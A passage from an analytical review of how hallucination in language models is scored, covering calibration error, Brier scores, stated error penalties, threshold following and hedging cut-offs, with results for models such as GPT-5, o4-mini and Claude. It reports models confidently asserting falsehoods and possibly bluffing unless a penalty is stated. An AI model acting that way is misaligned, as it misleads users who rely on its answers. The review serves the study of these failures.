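Phan and colleagues' method of choosing questions also raises the calibration error. They tried each question on several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and accepted short-answer questions only if every model failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and gets 100 of them wrong. A tester who keeps only those 100 questions will find a mean confidence of 90%, an accuracy of zero and a calibration error of 90%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is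 partly by design, and the same filter must distort calibration. The four models named above have calibration errors between 83% and 89%. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filtering, has an error of 73% and about the same accuracy as o1, though it answered only the questions without images. This fits the explanation, but the models also differ in other ways.

Faulty reference answers add a smaller distortion. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the reference on 15.4% of the public questions. When the reference is actually wrong, a model that gives the right answer with 95% confidence is scored as badly overconfident. This hardly affects a model with 3% accuracy, but it could account for a good part of the remaining error for a model that gets most questions right.

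### Ten questions about invented things

It is easier to see what each score leaves out on questions about invented entities, where every specific answer is false, than on HLE, where a model can be right. Suppose three models each answer ten such questions, like the one about the Dock Hill strike, with an invented fact every time. Model A's stated confidence is 50% for every answer. Model B's is 95% for five answers and 5% for the other five. Model C's is 60% for every answer.

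| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Mean calibration error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Confident errors at an 80% cut-off | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A and B tie on mean confidence, and C is the worst. But only B presents falsehoods as near-certainties, and it does so on half the questions. The average hides this because B's five very low-confidence answers offset those five. Someone who asks B about the Dock Hill strike still has an even chance of getting a made-up date marked 95% confident, and B's low confidence on other questions doesn't help them.

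On a test set of invented entities, mean calibration error equals mean confidence. No answer is correct, so aₖ is zero in every group and the gap |cₖ − aₖ| is just cₖ. The weighted average of these gaps is therefore the mean confidence of all the answers.

The Brier score ranks B last, which is correct on most views. Since every outcome is zero, the score is the average squared confidence, which equals the square of the mean confidence plus the variance of the confidences. A and C have no variance. B has the same mean as A, but its variance adds about 0.20 to the score. The RMS calibration error here is the square root of the Brier score, provided the tester keeps the 95% answers and the 5% answers in separate groups. If all ten went into one group, B's RMS error would be 0.50, again the same as A's.

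Squaring restores only part of the difference. A fourth model that stated 70% for each of its ten answers would have a Brier score of 0.49, worse than B's 0.45, although it made no confident errors at the 80% cut-off and B made five. No average over the whole range of confidence will always agree with a count of errors above a single cut-off. But the count has the weakness that its ranking can change with the cut-off. At 55%, the totals for A, B and C become 0, 5 and 10, and C looks worst instead of B. People who score confidence can fairly point out that their ranking doesn't change when a tester moves the cut-off.

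Average confidence also hides what a model is confident about. Suppose another model answers all ten questions with "I'm 95% sure that this does not exist." These are the best replies available, but its mean confidence is 95%, the same as if it had invented ten dates with 95% confidence. A tester who treats high average confidence on invented entities as evidence of hallucination would rate this model far worse than A, B or C, even though it recognized every entity as invented.

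Calibration error and the Brier score can avoid this mistake because they use the outcome as well as the confidence. If the tester grades the denial as correct, each reply has a gap of 0.05 and the Brier score is 0.0025. If the tester accepts only dates as answers and marks everything else wrong, the Brier score is 0.9025. The tester could instead fix the claim in advance by asking every model for the probability that the strike took place. The confident denial would then be recorded as 5%, and a low average would indicate, as the tester intends, that the models tended to reject the claim.

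### Perfect forecasts of wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues discuss HLE directly and argue that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. They imagine a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy. If the model instead answered every question correctly but still stated 0% confidence, its calibration error would be 100%, the worst possible.

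The Brier score gives the same results. Each answer from the always-wrong model contributes (0 − 0)² = 0, and each answer from the always-right model contributes (0 − 1)² = 1. Kalai and colleagues' objection therefore applies to the Brier score too, despite its advantage in the example with A, B and C.

How much the always-wrong model weakens the case for scoring confidence depends on the definition of hallucination. On the strict view, a falsehood that carries the clearest possible warning isn't a hallucination, so the model's perfect score isn't a flaw in the scoring. Kalai and colleagues answer that in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who disregard low-confidence warnings. People in the experiment with an AI partner did disregard such warnings, accepting some of its wrong turns even when every one of them carried a hedge.

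The always-right model is harder to dismiss, because no definition counts a true answer as a hallucination. The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Suppose one model is right on 90 of 100 questions and another on 50, and both state 60% confidence in every answer. The first has a calibration error of 0.30 and the second 0.10, so by this measure the model with 50 false answers looks three times as good as the model with 10. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly in this case, giving 0.18 to the more accurate model and 0.26 to the other, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

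A defender of these scores can accept both of Kalai and colleagues' examples but deny that they reveal a fault. Calibration error and the Brier score measure how well a model predicts whether the answer it has just given is correct. The always-wrong model predicts this perfectly, and the always-right model predicts it as badly as possible. Whether the model should have answered at all is a separate question, which HLE cannot test because it requires an answer every time. Kalai and colleagues come close to this position. They describe calibration error as a measure of probability estimates made after the fact and agree that such estimates can be useful.

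Grading the forecast is the right approach when someone other than the model decides what to do with the answer. A hospital, for example, might send doubtful answers to a specialist and use the rest. The always-wrong model would do little harm there because all its answers would go to the specialist, while the always-right model would waste the specialist's time and so deserve its terrible score. Grading the forecast is also right for a programmer who runs several models on a question and keeps the answer with the highest probability.

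Someone chatting with a model, however, usually gets prose without a probability, and the model has already decided whether to assert, hedge or abstain. A low calibration error on HLE shows that the model can give sensible probabilities when instructed to, but not that it uses the same information to decide what to assert when nobody asks for a probability. Kalai and colleagues would score that decision directly, by attaching a stated penalty to wrong answers.

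### When confidence rises with error

Filtering by confidence can still work when a model is quite miscalibrated. If the model inflates all its confidence scores without changing their order, a user can compensate by setting a higher cut-off. But if the model is more confident in its false answers than in its true ones, raising the cut-off would leave a larger share of false answers.

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, claims to have found this on multi-step questions. For instance, to name the river that runs through the birthplace of a novel's author, a model must identify the author, then the birthplace, then the river. Lathkar hypothesizes that giving a model one of the intermediate facts makes it more likely to invent the rest with confidence. Similarly, a person who might hold back if they knew nothing may feel close enough to the answer to guess once they know the author's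 name.

The main experiment used 160 three-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them using passages retrieved by a search, and Lathkar added zero, one, two or three correct intermediate facts to the prompt. He measured confidence from the wording, using the rate of hedging phrases and the density of named people, places and things. He then computed the probability that a random question from a "problem" group got a more confident answer than a random question from outside it. A value of 0.5 means confidence is unrelated to the grouping, and a higher value means the problem questions tended to get more confident answers.

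| Correct facts added | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

The value rises with one fact and then falls, and with all three it no longer differs significantly from 0.5. Lathkar takes this as proof that partial evidence increases confident wrong answers. He also reports checks that fit his account. When he left out the retrieved passages, one added fact gave a value of only 0.534, and he found no effect on a set of arithmetic problems. Stronger models had higher values, with 0.582 for Claude Haiku, 0.702 for Sonnet and 0.731 for Opus.

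The grouping doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A question belongs to the problem group if a more elaborate retrieval method, which follows links between the things mentioned in the documents, produced a better answer than ordinary retrieval did. That doesn't mean the ordinary answer was wrong. On MuSiQue as a whole, ordinary retrieval scored 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the reference answer, so most of its answers must have been poor in both groups. The comparison is therefore largely between wrong answers that better retrieval could have fixed and wrong answers that it couldn't. A value of 0.656 could occur even if the model were no more confident when wrong than when right.

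Lathkar also kept the groups fixed while he added facts to the prompt. Some answers presumably became correct, particularly with all three facts included, but their questions stayed in the problem group. The fall to 0.536 may therefore reflect good answers in both groups rather than the disappearance of confident errors. None of these values is the share of questions on which the model confidently asserted something false, which is the quantity in Lathkar's claim.

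The rise is small, at 0.043, and with 160 questions the sampling error on a single value is around 0.04. The error on the difference could be smaller because the questions were the same each time, but Lathkar's significance tests compare each value with 0.5, not 0.656 with 0.613. Elsewhere he reports 0.702 for Sonnet on 160 three-step MuSiQue questions with no facts added, apparently using a fuller measure of confidence. If changing the measure can move the value by 0.09, a change of 0.04 is weak evidence for a new law.

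Lathkar proposes a law that the number of facts needed to trigger the effect in a question with n steps is n/3, rounded down. This gives one fact for three steps, which matches his result for Sonnet. But Haiku peaked at two facts, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no rise after one. Lathkar's explanation is that weaker models need more evidence before they commit to an answer. This is possible, but it leaves the formula predicting little until someone tests it on new models. The formula also implies a peak at two facts for six-step questions, which he has not tested.

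He also tested a remedy by reminding the model how many of the facts it had and telling it to express real uncertainty about the rest. He reports a reduction of 0.118 but acknowledges that this compares GPT-4o with the reminder (0.538) to Claude Sonnet without it (0.656). GPT-4o's value without the reminder seems to have been 0.564, so the reduction within that model would be about 0.03.

In the same tests, when Lathkar asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence out of five, the value with one added fact was 0.684, compared with 0.564 when he judged confidence from the wording. The written ratings were therefore higher on the questions where better retrieval would have improved the answer. If those answers were also wrong more often, which Lathkar's grouping can't establish, a user who filtered by the ratings would have kept more of the wrong answers than one who went by the wording.

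## The view that errors should carry a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose scoring a model's decision to answer or abstain, rather than its confidence. A wrong answer would lose a set number of points, an abstention would lose none, and the question would include this rule so that the model can take it into account. The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. A tester would only need to grade each reply as correct, wrong or abstained, without any confidence values.

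### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. OpenAI points out that if a model is asked for the birthday of someone it knows nothing about, a guess of "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on any question graded in this way. The grader accepts at least one specific answer, and the number of possible answers is finite. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers being acceptable, at least one of them must therefore have a chance above zero. The expected score for that answer is also above zero, while abstaining always scores zero.

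They then examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with faults such as factual errors or hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one that contains hallucinations.

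Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, so Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks that reward guessing lead to models that guess. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is indirect. They show that accuracy ranks a guesser above a cautious model, but not how much of today's hallucination results from developers following that ranking. They also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and most of the prominent benchmarks rewarded guessing during that time.

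Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of the guesses to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. They prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the resulting model's error rate will be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The share of facts that appear once matters because it is a good estimate, first devised by Alan Turing, of how much the text left out. A model that imitates the text will give dates for unfamiliar people about as readily as the text gives them for familiar ones.

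The proof assumes that the model is calibrated in the weak sense that its probabilities for whole passages match how often such passages occur. A model that avoided these errors would have to be poorly calibrated in that sense. This is another case in which good calibration and frequent falsehoods go together, although Humanity's Last Exam measures a different kind of calibration, that of stated confidence.

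### Setting the price of an error

Let p be the probability that an answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points (the *error penalty*), and an abstention earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

Answering pays when this is greater than zero, which means that p(1 + L) must be greater than L. The model should therefore answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

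The right-hand side is the *correctness threshold*, t. With no penalty, t is zero and the model should always guess.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score, answer 60% likely to be right | Expected score, answer 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 |

A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive. In their experiment, Kalai and colleagues offer 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. An answer earns p points on average, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t turns them back into 1, −L and 0. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because it is easier to understand. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess should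 be more than 75% likely to be right.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections for a recognition system that may decline to classify an input. The American SAT also used to penalize errors, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That put the threshold at 20%, so a blind guess neither gained nor lost points on average.

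Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty to the model. They call a question an *open rubric* if it makes clear how the tester will score errors and abstentions. Consider a model with an answer that is 60% likely to be right. It should answer if L is 1 and abstain if L is 3, but if the penalty is hidden, it cannot tell which applies. Its score then depends partly on whether its habits happen to suit the tester's choice. With an open rubric, the same model can do well at every penalty by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining more as the penalty rises.

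They also want to add these rubrics to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Specialized hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards, and a good result on one can't make up for lower accuracy on all the other benchmarks.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues showed how much the penalty matters by running two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first with no scoring rule in the prompt and then with an instruction to make a best guess every time.

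| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, instructed to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, instructed to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no stated penalty, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives 56 more wrong answers per hundred questions. If each wrong answer loses L points, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L per hundred questions and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L. GPT-5-mini is therefore ahead whenever L is above 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of just under 8%, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who would want an answer with an 8% chance of being right.

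At L = 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2, both worse than the 0 a model would score by abstaining on every question. A model's score is positive only if the share of its attempted answers that are correct exceeds t. That share is about 43% for GPT-5-mini and 21% for o4-mini, both below the 50% that L = 1 requires.

With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini is also more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to abstaining more often, not to having less knowledge. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to attempt about 62 more questions per hundred, but it answered only 5.8 more per hundred correctly. If it kept the answers it already had right, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined, so abstaining on them was the better choice at any penalty above about 0.1 per wrong answer.

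The exact figures depend on the set-up. In an earlier comparison that OpenAI published, GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini) answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. With those figures, the order reverses at an even lower penalty, about 0.04.

### Four models and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four models from different companies to find out whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then checks whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise. The baseline is the average score of the same two answers without the check.

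The researchers ran all the SimpleQA questions with a closed rubric, meaning no scoring rule in the prompt, and again with open rubrics at four penalties. Each cell below shows the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
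| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowers it for every model. The second column scores the same replies with a penalty, so the difference between the columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check reduced that share from about 44% to 14% and the share of correct answers from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would show only the drop in correct answers.

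With open rubrics, the check raised the score of every model at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check. But the check also raised every score in the second column, where the prompt did not mention the penalty, so penalizing errors is enough to reverse the incentive even when the penalty is unstated.

At L = 0, errors carry no penalty and abstaining has no benefit, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in the third column therefore come from choosing between two attempts, not from abstaining. They show that a developer can build a second attempt into a model without losing accuracy, provided that the model switches to guessing when guessing scores better under the rubric.

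Stating the rule helped on its own. At L = 1 without the check, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. At L = 0, the instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, while the other three models gained at most one point. Claude had been declining about a third of the questions, so its ordinary accuracy was lower partly because it guessed less often.

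At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. At L = 3, this means fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were correct, although the prompt had made clear that answering when less than 75% confident would lower their expected score. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. A model could also have judged its chances fairly well but not applied the threshold to them, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The models did respond to the rule to some extent, since with one exception they abstained more as the threshold rose.

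### Hidden stakes and hedged answers

Chatbot users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A model might hold back whenever a prompt mentions a penalty and bluff the rest of the time, and an open rubric would not reveal this. Grok 4 scored 0.22 at L = 1 when the prompt stated the penalty, but an ordinary user would get something closer to the behavior that scored 0.02. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic in this respect. They defend open rubrics as a test of a different ability, adjusting caution to the stakes, much as students guess more in an exam than in daily life.

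*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deliberately hid the penalty from the products it tested, which look up documents before they answer. It deducted 4 points for each error, which implies a confidence threshold of 80%. The aim was to measure how readily each product abstains as sold, rather than how well it follows scoring instructions. Someone choosing a product for customers who won't state a penalty in their questions needs this kind of test more than one that discloses the penalty.

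The choice of penalty is harder to defend. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. No single value of L is right for all of these cases. They answer that a stated penalty need not match the real harm as long as it is clear enough for a model to respond to, and that testers can use several penalties to see how the model's behavior changes. They accept that a closed test with a suitable penalty for each question could measure whether a model recognizes which errors are serious, which their test cannot, but they note that the different harms are difficult to assess.

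Using several penalties doesn't settle how to rank models, because their order can change with the penalty. In the open-rubric results without the check, GPT-5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4 at L = 0 (0.50 to 0.49) but lower at L = 1 (0.18 to 0.22). A leaderboard with one headline number must still favor some penalty, as AA-Omniscience does with its fixed one.

A more basic limitation is that the three grades ignore hedging. "I think it was in 1921" earns full credit if it is right and the full penalty if it is wrong, just as if the model had been certain. Yona and colleagues' model has 100 answers, each 60% likely to be right. At L = 3, giving all 100 would have an expected score of 60 − 3 × 40, or −60, so the model should withhold them all, even if it could have hedged each one. People who reserve the word "hallucination" for confident falsehoods would see this as punishing a model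 for hedging, which is what they want it to do.

Kalai and colleagues describe their three grades as deliberately simple and say it would be desirable to adapt evaluations to phrases such as "I would guess". OpenAI's post calls for partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, but the formula gives none for a hedged answer. A tester could penalize hedged wrong answers less than unhedged ones. That would bring back the problem of the model that hedges everything, unless hedged correct answers also earned less than a full point.

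OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument. Three of the four researchers work or have worked there, and the comparison on SimpleQA concerns a newer OpenAI model that looks worse than its predecessor on accuracy but much better once errors are penalized. A company that had trained its models to abstain more would benefit if leaderboards began to reward abstention. The researchers disclose these affiliations in the article, and the main results don't especially favor OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score in every column of the table, and GPT-5 is among the models that scored below zero at the higher penalties. The arithmetic on GPT-5-mini is also easy to check, and the researchers have published their code. OpenAI's interest therefore gives readers more reason to question which examples the researchers chose and which benchmarks they want changed than to doubt the figures.

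### Whether models follow the threshold

An open rubric might make a model more cautious in general just because the prompt contains the words "abstain" and "penalty", without the model comparing its chance of being right with the number in the prompt. To separate these two effects, Moon tested twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of training. On 500 short factual questions, Moon varied the threshold and whether the prompt included an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

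| Average abstention rate | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a far larger effect than the threshold, which had almost none. Without the line, a stricter threshold even led to slightly fewer abstentions. Moon also compared decisions on each question across thresholds. A model that followed the rule and kept the same beliefs would never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one, but the models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the least consistent version.

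A model that abstains on more than 90% of questions at every threshold may still be consistent, because it might put its chances of being right below 50% on nearly all of them. But those estimates would be far too low. When Moon used a separate procedure to estimate each answer's chance of being right, the models could answer 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold and get 71% of those right.

Moon then supplied the missing estimate. For 50 questions, each model saw its own earlier answer, a stated probability that it was correct, and the scoring rule, and only had to choose whether to give the answer. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means strictly following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Some models relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate how well they compare a probability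 with the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when they had to decide about their own answers with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by less than 4 percentage points.

These results don't directly apply to the much larger models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, which mostly did abstain more as the threshold rose. But even large models seem to follow thresholds loosely. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. A high abstention rate under an open rubric is therefore weak evidence that a model is taking the stated penalty into account. The tester also needs to know how the rate changes with the threshold and which questions the model declines.

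One way around the problem is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and withheld the answer if the probability was below t. At the 50% threshold, this beat the "I abstain" line for all twelve versions. But when Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA questions and used it on PopQA, the result at the 75% threshold was worse than abstaining on everything. This approach also requires a confidence value, which scoring by penalties was supposed to make unnecessary.

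### Training with the penalty

If models don't follow a stated threshold, developers could train them to follow it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Several groups have trained models with a fixed penalty for errors, but that builds in a single threshold, and a user with different needs would have to retrain the model or choose another model. Wu and colleagues tried to train one model for all thresholds by putting a random threshold in each prompt and setting the penalty to match, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold.

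He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this failure to a detail of the training algorithm. For each question the algorithm samples a group of replies, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose half the replies in a group are correct and half are wrong:

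| | t = 50% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a correct reply | 1 | 1 |
| Score for a wrong reply | −1 | −9 |
| Group average | 0 | −4 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 5 |
| Adjusted score, correct reply | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted score, wrong reply | −1 | −1 |

The penalty for the wrong replies is nine times as large at the higher threshold, but the adjusted scores are identical after the division. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome, such as wrong answers and abstentions. Only a group that contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions can preserve the difference in penalty, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

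They leave out the division. Without it, a few groups with very large penalties can dominate the training, because L grows without limit as t approaches 100%. So they multiply all the scores for a given threshold by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raise b from 0 to 1. The large penalties early in training help the model learn to distinguish thresholds, and the smaller ones later keep it stable. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, so the threshold remains t.

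With this method, a model with 4 billion parameters did respond to the threshold stated in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate, averaged over eight benchmarks, rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer everything, it was almost as accurate as a model trained in the ordinary way (57.4% against 58.2%). He and colleagues believe this is the first successful training of a single model to follow any stated threshold. The result shows that Wu and colleagues' failure was not inevitable, although 81% accuracy is still well short of the 90% threshold.

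Scores were still lowest on obscure factual questions, where hallucination is the main worry. He and colleagues average a model's score over thresholds from 0% to 90%, on a scale where always abstaining earns 0. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, their 30-billion-parameter model scored −0.132. The same model with ordinary training scored −0.309, but a model that never answered would have scored higher than both. They suggest that errors on such questions usually come from missing knowledge, which makes a threshold less useful for separating questions the model can solve from those it can't. But a model that lacks the knowledge should abstain at almost any penalty, so the negative score means that it still often fails to detect when its knowledge is missing.

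Trained caution may also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, by a different method, on examples at four thresholds. The model learned to answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, attempting 64% at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. When Moon added a line to the prompt asking for a reply of a few words, the model went back to answering 93% of the questions.

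## How sure an answer must sound before it counts as confident

Penalty scoring doesn't need to define how confident an answer must sound, because a hedged guess gains or loses as many points as an unhedged one. Counting confident falsehoods separately does require a threshold. Researchers set it differently, and moving it can change a model's rate of confident falsehoods by tens of percentage points.

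### One hedged guess under several rules

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label every answer as either a refusal or a hallucination. Its instructions count any specific guess as a hallucination, even if the guess is hedged or happens to be correct. One example in the instructions is the reply "I am not sure, but his name might be John," which a model might give when asked for the name of an invented man's father.

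The rule suits their purpose, which was to find out which kinds of fact lead a model to make something up. They asked four small models 3,000 questions about invented people, companies, landmarks and other things, covering 15 kinds of fact. The models invented more answers for what the researchers call linear relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country. In a linear relation, a simple formula takes the model's internal representation of the subject close to its representation of the answer. For this test, the researchers needed to know whether a model produced an answer, not how it phrased it. But their hallucination rate also includes any hedged guesses, and nobody can tell how many there were from only two labels.

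The models may have given few hedged answers, because the researchers told them to answer with a single short phrase. Without that instruction, the average hallucination rate fell from 87% to 27% for Qwen2.5-7B and from about 20% to 0.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers instead told the models to say "I don't know" unless they knew the answer, none of the four models had an average rate above 4%.

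Kim and colleagues would not call the reply about John a hallucination, since their examples of expressed uncertainty include answers that begin "I am not sure but maybe".

Sadi and colleagues give each reply two labels, one for correctness and one for wording. They code a reply as "hedged" if it contains a phrase like "I think" or "might", and as "assertive" if it contains a word like "definitely". Everything else is "qualified", which covers plain statements as well as answers with "likely" or "generally". If the father's name isn't John, the reply is wrong and hedged. With separate labels, readers can draw the line themselves, and in this study its position makes a great difference:

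| Wording that counts as confident | Confident errors per 100 attempted answers |
|---|---|
| Only "definitely" and similar | 1 |
| Also plain statements, "likely" and "generally" | 33 |
| Also "I think" and "might" | 44 |

A tester who required emphatic wording would find almost no confident errors, because the models hardly ever used it. The middle row includes some weak hedges, as Sadi and colleagues acknowledge, so "It was likely 1921" gets the same code as "It was 1921". The share of answers that were wrong without any sign of doubt must therefore be somewhat below 33%.

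### Partial credit

A graded scale gives a tentative claim some of the credit that an abstention would earn. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, use one to test whether models claim to know about bacteria that don't exist. Their test, on a website of the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, has four sets of 50 invented names:

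- two English words, such as "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
- an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Pseudobacterium coli"

The model only picks a label for how much it knows about the bacterium and doesn't have to describe it. "Limited" means basic facts or context, "intermediate" means several specific details, and "extensive" means in-depth information. Two of the three versions of the question also offer "NA", for no information. A refusal or "NA" earns 3 points, "limited" 2, "intermediate" 1 and "extensive" 0, and the model's score is the average.

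Münch and colleagues tested 57 models. If only claims of "intermediate" or "extensive" knowledge count as hallucinations, the rates run from 0–0.5% for the leading models to about 65% for the weakest. If claims of "limited" knowledge count as partial hallucinations, the range becomes roughly 0.5% to 92%. Including "limited" therefore raises the highest rate by about 27 points but barely changes the lowest rates, which belong to models that rarely claimed any knowledge.

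"Limited" is also the hardest label to interpret. A model that picks it for "Escherichia phantasmus" may mean that it knows about the genus *Escherichia*, which is real, and the label only requires basic context. That explanation doesn't apply to "Blue Apple". One version of the question also doesn't offer "NA", so a model that keeps to the permitted labels can earn at most 2 points there. If it always picks the most cautious permitted label, it will average 2.67 over the three versions rather than 3.

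The reply about John doesn't fit this scale exactly, because the models rate their knowledge instead of stating facts. The closest label is probably "limited", which would earn two-thirds of the credit. But averaging the points, like averaging confidence, hides how the claims are distributed. A model that always picks "limited" averages 2 points, the same as a model that claims "extensive" knowledge of a third of the nonexistent bacteria and picks "NA" for the rest.

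### Moving a numeric cut-off

When a model states a probability with each answer, the line becomes a number, τ. Using pᵢ for the confidence stated with answer i and yᵢ for whether it is correct (1) or wrong (0), the confident-error rate over n questions is

E(τ) = (1/n) Σ 1[pᵢ ≥ τ and yᵢ = 0]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts the wrong answers with a confidence of at least τ and divides by the number of questions. Abstentions add nothing to the count but stay in the denominator. At τ = 0, every wrong answer counts, however low its confidence. Raising τ never increases the rate.

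Suppose two models, D and E, are each asked 100 questions. Model D gives 35 wrong answers, stating 60% confidence in 20 of them, 75% in 10, 85% in 4 and 99% in 1. Model E gives only 20 wrong answers, but states 99% confidence in 10 of them, 92% in 5, 75% in 3 and 60% in 2.

| Cut-off τ | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 70% | 15% | 18% |
| 80% | 5% | 15% |
| 90% | 1% | 15% |
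| 95% | 1% | 10% |

At a cut-off of 50%, D looks much worse than E, but at 95%, E has ten times as many confident errors as D. Both rankings are valid because they apply to different users. D would do more harm to someone who acts on any answer more likely right than wrong, while E would do more harm to someone who acts only on near-certainties. Publishing only one point of the curve in effect chooses between these users, so a tester who wants to let them choose for themselves needs to publish the whole curve.

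The curve also connects the count of confident errors to the averages. A wrong answer with confidence pᵢ counts at every cut-off from 0 up to pᵢ, so it adds pᵢ/n to the area under the curve:

∫₀¹ E(τ) dτ = (1/n) Σ pᵢ, summed over the wrong answers

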